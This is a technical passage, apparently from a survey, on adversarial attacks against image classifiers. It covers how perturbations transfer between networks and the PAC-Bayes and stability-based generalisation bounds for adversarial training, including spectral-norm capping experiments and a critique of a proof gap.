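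The third attack transferred worst, but it also had a different goal. It targeted the label to which the source network assigned the lowest probability, and another network may need a different perturbation to reach that label. Its result is therefore weak evidence about how the number of steps affects transfer.

A recent benchmark gives a clearer comparison. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50 with many methods at the same budget of 16, and tested the examples on other networks. The iterative attacks below all took ten steps. The last column averages the success rates on seven other ordinary networks, three convolutional and four based on transformers:

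| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on seven other networks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| Plain iterative | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 86.7% |

Plain iteration doubled the success rate on the source network and reduced it on the others by about a third. Momentum, which averages the gradient over earlier steps, more than reversed this drop. Variance tuning also uses gradients at nearby inputs. MEF searches for perturbations in flat regions, where the loss stays high under small changes to the input. It had the best results among the attacks that change only how they compute or combine gradients.

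The benchmark's own averages show a smaller gap between FGSM and plain iteration, 30.3 against 27.7 per cent, because they include the source network among the targets. Wang and colleagues warn that many papers on transfer make unfair comparisons, and they found that several newer methods did worse than the older variance tuning method.

### Gradient similarity and smoothness

A short calculation shows what transfer requires. If a Euclidean single-step perturbation from one network is applied to another, the second network's loss rises by at least

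$$\varepsilon\|g'\|_2\cos\theta-\frac{L'\varepsilon^2}{2},$$

where $g'$ and $L'$ are the second network's gradient and smoothness constant, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\|g'\|_2=4$ and $L'=20$, a 60-degree angle guarantees a rise of 0.1. At 80 degrees the expression is negative and guarantees nothing.

*TRS* (2021) gives a related bound on the probability that an example made for one network fools another. It has the form $C-k\sqrt{1-S}$, where $S$ measures how similar the networks' loss gradients are. If the networks are less smooth, $C$ falls and $k$ rises, which weakens the bound. These are lower bounds on transfer, so an attack may still transfer when the gradients are dissimilar or the networks are less smooth.

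*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives another lower bound from the same two properties to explain why slightly robust networks are good sources of transferable examples. It measures smoothness on the data, which is no larger than the global smoothness constant. Adversarial training tends to make the source network smoother, but it could also make its gradients less like those of an ordinary target, so more robustness in the source is not guaranteed to improve transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of how robust models become better attackers, used free adversarial training to produce its robust networks.

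### Does iteration make an attack specific to one network?

Extra steps let an attack exploit the curvature of the loss, so they help on a second network only if that network's loss curves in a similar way. In the earlier example with loss $\delta_1+20\delta_2^2$, a converged attack reached about $(0.025,\,0.097)$ and raised the loss about twice as much as the FGM perturbation $(0.1,\,0)$. A second network with the loss $\delta_1-20\delta_2^2$ would have the same gradient at the centre but the opposite curvature. The FGM perturbation would still raise this loss by 0.1, but the converged one would lower it by 0.16.

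This could explain why the results from training differ from those from separate networks. Copies of a network from neighbouring epochs probably share most of their curvature, and the many-step attacks of Zheng and colleagues transferred well between them. Separately trained networks may share less curvature, and plain iteration did worse on them. Attacks that average gradients over steps or nearby inputs may work better because they smooth out some of the curvature specific to the source network.

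The earlier exponential bound allows the gap between two attacks to grow with path length, but it limits only how far a recomputed attack moves, not how much effectiveness the old perturbation loses. The earlier example with two nearly equal peaks showed that the old perturbation can remain almost as effective even when the recomputed attack has moved far from it.

Perturbation length also complicates the comparison of FGSM with plain iteration. In the 2026 benchmark, the iterative attacks took ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. Under plain iteration, an entry of the perturbation reaches $\varepsilon$ only if the gradient's sign there is the same at every step, and a single reversal leaves it at $0.8\varepsilon$ or less. FGSM moves every entry with a non-zero gradient by the full $\varepsilon$, so its perturbations are usually longer. Momentum also lengthens the perturbation, by making the signs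 steadier, and this may explain part of its advantage.

The length of the perturbation probably matters, because Kurakin and colleagues found that transfer improves with attack power. Between two Inception v3 networks, raising $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 16 increased the number of transferred examples by more than 20 per cent, while the number that fooled the source network rose by less than 1 per cent. Neither the 2016 experiment nor the 2026 benchmark is a clean test of specificity, which would vary only the number of steps, keep the loss, goal and Euclidean length the same, and count errors on all images.

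## What direction stability contributes to guarantees for adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a network to attacked training images, but the goal is accuracy on unseen attacked images. When Farnia and colleagues trained AlexNet on multi-step attacks, its accuracy under attack was 99 per cent on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 50 per cent on the test images. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on this gap, calculated from the trained network and the size of the training set. The bounds on how far an attack moves were a step towards deriving such a limit.

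### Adding noise to the weights

The proof uses PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). If a network keeps its accuracy when random noise blurs its weights, its success cannot depend on finely tuned weights that happen to suit the training images. The argument runs as follows:

1. Before training, fix a prior, which is a Gaussian distribution over possible weights. It is centred at zero and has standard deviation $\xi$ for every weight.
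2. Train the network to get weights $w$, and surround them with a cloud of noisy copies $w+u$, where $u$ is Gaussian noise with the same $\xi$.
3. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem, which limits how far the cloud's average error on new data can exceed its average error on the training data. The limit grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the cloud and the prior, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Here it equals $\|w\|_2^2/(2\xi^2)$.
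4. Show that the noise barely changes the scores, so that the limit also covers the trained network at the centre of the cloud.

The last step needs some room for error. Define the margin of an image as the correct label's score minus the highest other score. Let $\hat E_\gamma$ be the share of training images with a margin of at most $\gamma$, and $E_0$ the probability that a new image has a margin of at most zero. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. Margins then move by less than $\gamma/2$, and

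$$E_0\le\hat E_\gamma+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6n/\eta)}{n-1}}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the random choice of $n$ training images.

With 50,000 images and $\eta=0.01$, a KL divergence of 100 gives a last term of 0.19, so the error on new images is at most 19 percentage points above $\hat E_\gamma$. Above a divergence of about 3,100, the last term exceeds 1 and the bound is useless, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

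Doubling the noise in the weights divides the divergence by four but also changes the scores more. Let $S$ measure the scores' sensitivity to the weights, so that noise of size $\xi$ changes the scores by at most $S\xi$. The largest permitted noise is then about $\gamma/(4S)$, which gives a divergence of $8S^2\|w\|_2^2/\gamma^2$ and a bound on the gap roughly proportional to $S\|w\|_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$.

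The prior must not depend on the training data, but the best $\xi$ depends on the trained weights. The proof therefore fixes a grid of possible spectral norms in advance, which adds only a logarithmic term.

### Where the attack direction enters

Under attack, the network's output is $f_w(x+\delta_w(x))$, so new weights change both the function and its input. Farnia and colleagues separate the two effects:

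$$\|f_{w+u}(x+\delta_{w+u})-f_w(x+\delta_w)\|_2\le\|f_{w+u}(x+\delta_{w+u})-f_w(x+\delta_{w+u})\|_2+P_d\,\|\delta_{w+u}-\delta_w\|_2 .$$

The first term on the right compares two networks at the same input, so the score bound of Neyshabur and colleagues covers it. The second term is the distance between the attacks on the two networks, multiplied by the largest factor by which the network can stretch a difference between inputs. Lemma 5 bounds that distance for the single-step attack, and Lemma 6 bounds it for the multi-step attack.

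Let $B$ be the largest possible input length, $h$ the number of units per layer and $\|W_i\|_F$ the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W_i$. Write $\bar L$ for the spectral bound on $L$, and $\bar s=\varepsilon\bar L/\kappa$. Theorem 2 gives, for the Euclidean FGM,

$$E_0^{\mathrm{fgm}}\le\hat E_\gamma^{\mathrm{fgm}}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi+d\ln\frac{dn\ln M}{\eta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right),$$

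$$\Phi=P_d^2\,(1+\bar s)^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

The $O$ hides a constant factor. The theorem assumes smooth activations and the lower bound on the gradient norm from the earlier sections. It also assumes that each layer's spectral norm is within a factor $M$ of the geometric mean of all the layers' spectral norms. For ReLU networks, Neyshabur and colleagues could rescale the layers to equal norms without changing the function, but smooth activations do not allow this.

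Without an attack, $\varepsilon$ and $\bar s$ are zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary bound. An unstable attack direction therefore introduces a factor of $1+\bar s$ into the bound. Here $\bar s$ is the ratio $s$ computed with the spectral formula instead of the true $L$.

Theorem 3 is the version for PGM. It has an extra $r$ inside the logarithm, and it replaces $1+\bar s$ by

$$1+\frac{\bar q}{2}\big(1+\bar q+\dots+\bar q^{\,r-1}\big),\qquad\bar q=\frac{2\alpha\bar L}{\kappa}.$$

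The proof of Theorem 3 omits the same term as Lemma 6. As a fixed path is divided into more and more steps, the whole factor therefore goes to 1, as if the attack direction did not depend on the weights. The linear counterexample refutes the lemma but not the theorem, which concerns error rates and has an unspecified constant. Theorem 3 is unproved but may still be true.

Under the lemma's assumptions, the corrected recursion gives the factor $1+\tfrac12\big[(1+\bar q)^r-1\big]$, which could serve as a replacement. The rest of the proof carries over with different constants.

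### The condition at the experimental settings

As Farnia and colleagues stress, the published factor stays finite for any number of steps if $\bar q<1$. Their attack does not meet this condition in any realistic network. With $\varepsilon=2.44$ and $r=15$, the step size $\alpha=2\varepsilon/r$ is 0.325, so the condition becomes $\bar L<1.54\kappa$. No gradient is longer than $P_d$, so $\kappa$ is at most $P_d$, while $\bar L$ is $P_d$ times the sum of the products $P_1,\dots,P_d$. The condition therefore requires that sum to be below 1.54.

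If every layer has spectral norm 1, the sum equals the number of layers, so the condition fails for networks with two or more layers. If the norms are 1.6, the cap that worked best for AlexNet under PGM, the first layer alone exceeds the limit.

The bounds still hold formally when the condition fails, apart from the gap in the proof, but they grow exponentially with the number of steps. These are the smallest possible factors for five layers, calculated with $\kappa$ at its upper limit $P_d$:

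| Spectral norm of each layer | FGM, Theorem 2 | PGM, Theorem 3 | PGM, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | $3.5\times10^7$ | $1.3\times10^9$ |
| 1.6 | 63 | $9\times10^{17}$ | $2\times10^{18}$ |

At norm 1.6, the correction roughly doubles a number that was already far too large to be useful, so the missing term makes little practical difference at the paper's settings. The term does matter for the logic of the proof and for attacks with very small steps.

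### What the spectral-norm experiments support

All these factors shrink as the layers' spectral norms shrink, so Farnia and colleagues capped the norms during training. Whenever a layer's norm exceeded a chosen $\beta$, they scaled the layer down until its norm equalled $\beta$. They chose $\beta$ from four to six candidate values using 500 held-out images. The cap lengthened PGM training of AlexNet by 5 per cent.

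They tested 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method. Test accuracy rose in 31, stayed the same to the nearest per cent in 11, and fell in none. Their list of candidates included having no cap, which gave some protection against a fall. Here are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy measured under the attack used in training:

| Network and training | Training accuracy, no cap | Test accuracy, no cap | Training accuracy, capped | Test accuracy, capped |
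|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, no attack | 100% | 79% | 100% | 79% |
| AlexNet, Euclidean FGM | 98% | 54% | 93% | 63% |
| AlexNet, Euclidean PGM | 99% | 50% | 92% | 62% |
| AlexNet, maximum-norm FGM | 100% | 51% | 67% | 56% |
| AlexNet, maximum-norm PGM | 99% | 44% | 86% | 54% |
| ResNet, no attack | 100% | 80% | 100% | 83% |
| ResNet, Euclidean PGM | 99% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Two hidden layers, no attack | 99% | 51% | 79% | 56% |
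| Two hidden layers, Euclidean FGM | 57% | 36% | 66% | 49% |

For AlexNet, the paper reports gains of 9 points under FGM and 11 under PGM, although the rounded PGM figures in the table differ by 12.

The method clearly helped these networks, but the results are weak evidence for the direction bounds. The theorems cover only Euclidean attacks, yet AlexNet also gained 5 and 10 points under the maximum norm, where the attacks use the gradient's sign and no Lipschitz bound on the direction exists. The standard AlexNet uses ReLUs, for which $L$ is infinite, but it gained slightly more than the ELU version, which improved by 8 points under each Euclidean attack. Some networks also gained when trained without attacks, where the attack direction plays no part.

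The theorems would at least predict the larger gains under attack. AlexNet gained nothing in ordinary training, where the gap between training and test accuracy was 21 points. Under PGM the gap was 49 points, so any regulariser had more room to narrow it.

Other regularisers also helped. In the PGM experiment, AlexNet's validation accuracy was 48 per cent without regularisation, 52 with dropout, 54 with batch normalisation, 55 with weight decay and 60 with the cap. This comparison favours the cap, because the paper reports only one setting each for dropout and weight decay. A cap on the convolution filters alone, which leaves the layers' true norms much higher, also reached only 55 per cent. This is good evidence that the norm of the whole layer matters, but it does not show whether the benefit comes from steadier attack directions.

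The cap also made it harder for AlexNet to memorise random labels, and it made an ordinarily trained AlexNet more robust. Both results are consistent with the cap limiting what the network can learn in general. But in the last row of the table, training accuracy rose along with test accuracy, so the cap apparently also made that network easier to train.

Farnia and colleagues report that capping the spectral norms tightened their bounds by a factor of about $10^5$ for FGM and PGM, compared with $10^2$ for ordinary training. The bounds for FGM and PGM contain more powers of the spectral norms, so they would shrink faster even if the attacks did not become more stable. A direct test, which the paper does not include, would add small noise to the weights of capped and uncapped networks, recompute the attacks and compare how far they moved.

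### Bounding the worst margin instead

Xiao and colleagues showed that a PAC-Bayes proof does not require a stable attack direction. It is enough that the margin under attack barely changes, and for the exact worst-case attack this follows from the ordinary score bound.

Let $m_w(x')$ be the correct label's score minus another label's score at input $x'$. Let $a$ be the point in the ball around $x$ where $m_w$ is smallest, and $b$ the point where $m_{w+u}$ is smallest. Since $a$ minimises $m_w$, replacing $a$ by $b$ cannot lower it:

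$$m_w(a)-m_{w+u}(b)\le m_w(b)-m_{w+u}(b).$$

The right-hand side compares two networks at the same input. Swapping their roles gives the matching inequality in the other direction, so

$$\Big|\min_{x'}m_w(x')-\min_{x'}m_{w+u}(x')\Big|\le\max_{x'}\big|m_w(x')-m_{w+u}(x')\big| .$$

The argument holds even if $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the ball. In the earlier example with loss $\delta^2+w\delta$, a weight change of 0.002 reversed the best perturbation. By the same reasoning, the highest loss for $\varepsilon=0.1$ could change by at most $0.002\times0.1=0.0002$, and it stayed the same.

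The difference between two scores moves at most twice as far as the scores do. For any input of length up to $B$, the worst-case difference therefore moves by at most

$$2e\,(B+\varepsilon)\,P_d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i .$$

Xiao and colleagues then rewrite the PAC-Bayes lemma in terms of these worst-case differences. The resulting bound has the same form as Theorem 2 but without the factor $1+\bar s$ or the terms with $M$. It doesn't require a gradient floor or a smooth activation, and it doesn't include the number of attack steps. Compared with the ordinary bound for ReLU networks, the main term changes only from $B$ to $B+\varepsilon$. At the CIFAR-10 attack power of 2.44, that is an increase of at most 5 per cent.

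The inequality also holds for any other set of permitted inputs, as long as their lengths are limited. It works for other architectures too, given a suitable score bound, and the paper includes a version for a simple residual network.

### Worst-case error and error under one attack

The two theorems concern different errors. Farnia and colleagues compare a network's error under FGM on new images with that on the training images. Xiao and colleagues count an image as an error if the network mislabels any point in its ball. This worst-case error on new images is at least as high as the error under any particular attack in the ball, so a useful bound on it would also cover FGM, PGM and every stronger attack in the same ball.

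In exchange, the training term is also a worst case, which nobody can compute exactly for large networks. PGM gives only a lower bound on it, so using a measured PGM error in the theorem does not give a valid guarantee. A verification program could give an upper bound, but it would need much more computation. Theorem 2, by contrast, uses training errors that anyone can measure.

The short proof doesn't transfer to FGM, because $a$ must be the true minimiser, but it does extend to attacks that come close. If an attack always reaches a margin within $c$ of the worst one on both networks, the margin under attack moves by at most $c$ more than the inequality allows. The PAC-Bayes argument still works if the total stays below $\gamma/2$. The consistent losses that Mądry and colleagues found across random restarts are more relevant here than the inconsistent directions, although consistent losses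 don't prove that $c$ is small.

Xiao and colleagues concede that bounds of this kind are far too large in practice, above $10^9$ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. They calculated them for VGG-19, a 19-layer image network:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap, ordinary training | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Bound, ordinary training | $1.33\times10^4$ | $1.34\times10^9$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
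| Measured gap, adversarial training | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Bound, adversarial training | $3.23\times10^4$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

These bounds all exceed 1, the highest possible error rate, so they don't constrain the networks' accuracy. They shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of images, so bringing the adversarial bound for CIFAR-10 below 1 would take roughly $10^{26}$ images with the same weights and margins.

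Since the worst-case bound has almost the same form as the ordinary one, the team argues that terms like $\bar s$ are artefacts of earlier proofs and do not explain why robustness generalises badly. They suggest the reason is that adversarial training produces weights with larger norms relative to the margins.

The first half of this is convincing for the worst-case error, since their proof works without those terms. The table gives less support to the second half, because the bound grows least on MNIST, where the measured gap grows most. Going from ordinary to adversarial training multiplies the bound by 2.4 on MNIST, 45 on CIFAR-10 and 49 on CIFAR-100, while the measured gap grows by factors of 8.6, 5.6 and 3.3, respectively.

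### Later PAC-Bayes bounds

Later papers have moved away from direction stability. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, kept the approach of Farnia and colleagues, including the gradient floor, but allowed the noise added to weights within a layer to be correlated, where earlier proofs add independent noise to every weight. This adds terms to the bound that depend on the correlation matrices. The PGM version of the bound has the same gap as Theorem 3.

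The extended version, *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), replaces this foundation with the worst-case margin argument because the direction term made the older bound much looser. It keeps the correlation terms, and its training method penalises correlated weights. Both kinds of correlation term are smallest when the noise is independent, so the theorem gives a reason to discourage correlation. Correlated noise does not give a tighter guarantee than independent noise.

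Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) use neither approach in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*. Their classifier takes a majority vote over many copies of a network, with random noise in both the weights and the input. This is a form of randomised smoothing, which certifies a radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction. The proof compares noisy and noise-free scores without computing an attack. Spectral norms affect both the certified radius and the generalisation bound, so the method penalises them during training.

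*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) treats the score bound of Neyshabur and colleagues as the essential ingredient in tight results of this kind, and lists adversarial settings among its extensions.

### When a jump in the attack affects training

Direction stability matters more in another kind of guarantee, which comes from analyzing the training process. Suppose two training runs start from the same weights and use datasets that differ in a single image. Training is algorithmically stable if the final networks are nearly the same, whichever image differs. No single image then has much influence, so the network should do about as well on new images as on its training images.

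Adversarial training updates the weights with the gradient of the highest loss in the ball, taken with respect to the weights. That gradient depends on where the highest loss occurs. Let $A$ be the most the weight gradient can change per unit of distance in the weights, and $C$ the most it can change per unit of distance in the input. The worst inputs for two sets of weights lie in the same ball, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The weight gradient of the adversarial loss therefore changes by at most

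$$A\,\|w'-w\|_2+2\varepsilon C .$$

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) states this as a lemma. The second term does not vanish as the weights get closer, because the worst perturbation can jump. In the one-number example, the highest loss is $\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon|w|$. Its slope jumps from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ as $w$ passes zero, a change of exactly $2\varepsilon C$, since $C=1$ there.

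*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) shows where such kinks occur in linear regression. Under the Euclidean norm, the term that the attack adds has a kink only where all the weights are zero. Under the maximum norm, it has a kink wherever any weight is zero, and under the $\ell_1$ norm, wherever the two largest weights are equal in absolute value. The corresponding single-step attacks change direction abruptly at these points.

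Now follow the two training runs with learning rate $a$. Most steps use an image that both datasets share, and the distance $\Delta_t$ between the two sets of weights then satisfies

$$\Delta_{t+1}\le(1+aA)\,\Delta_t+2a\varepsilon C .$$

The corrected recursion for multi-step attacks has the same form, with a factor slightly above 1 and a constant added at every step. *PRBench* (2025) includes this recursion in its stability analysis but omits the learning rate from the constant. When the rate is below 1, this omission only makes the bound looser.

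If the adversarial loss is convex in the weights and the learning rate is small enough, the factor $1+aA$ can be replaced by 1. Let $K$ be the most the loss can change per unit of distance in the weights. After $T$ steps in a single pass through $n$ images, *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) limits the expected generalisation gap to the order of

$$2\varepsilon C\,K\,aT+\frac{K^2aT}{n}.$$

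For a fixed $aT$, more images shrink the second term but not the first. The paper relates the first term to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on new images falls late in training while its robustness on the training images keeps improving. Like robust overfitting, the bound grows with attack power and training time, but it is only an upper limit, so it cannot prove that jumps in the perturbation cause the overfitting.

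An earlier bound by Xing and colleagues has $K^2a\sqrt T$ in place of the first term. It needs no smoothness assumption, but it does not change with $\varepsilon$, whereas in practice robust overfitting gets worse as $\varepsilon$ grows. The 2024 analysis keeps the jump term and makes the rest depend on the data, through the variance of the gradients and the loss at the start of training. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extends the approach to groups of agents that train together. Its bound also has one part due to the perturbation and another that accumulates over the steps.

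A stable attack direction would remove the constant term $2\varepsilon C$. If the worst perturbation moves by at most $c\,\|w'-w\|_2$, this term becomes $cC\,\|w'-w\|_2$ and the weight gradient no longer jumps. The earlier bound on the maximiser provides such a $c$ whenever $s<1$ and the gradient shift $D$ is proportional to the weight change. Xiao, Qin and colleagues get a similar result by assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. If the input gradient changes by at most $C'$ per unit of weight change, the weight gradient then has Lipschitz constant $A+CC'/\mu$.

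Neither assumption suits typical trained networks. The condition $s<1$ is very strict for confident predictions. The other assumption requires a concave loss, but in Mehouachi and Jabari's plots the loss was roughly convex around training images.

A practical alternative is to smooth the adversarial loss in the weights while still allowing the perturbation to change abruptly. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) uses the Moreau envelope, which replaces the loss at $w$ with the lowest value, over all weights $v$, of the loss at $v$ plus a penalty on the squared distance between $v$ and $w$. In the one-number example, this rounds off the corner at $w=0$. The method removes the extra term from the stability bound and reduced robust overfitting in experiments. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) also argues for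 smoothing when training against attacks that change only a few pixels. It proves that the adversarial loss is Lipschitz in the weights but not smooth.
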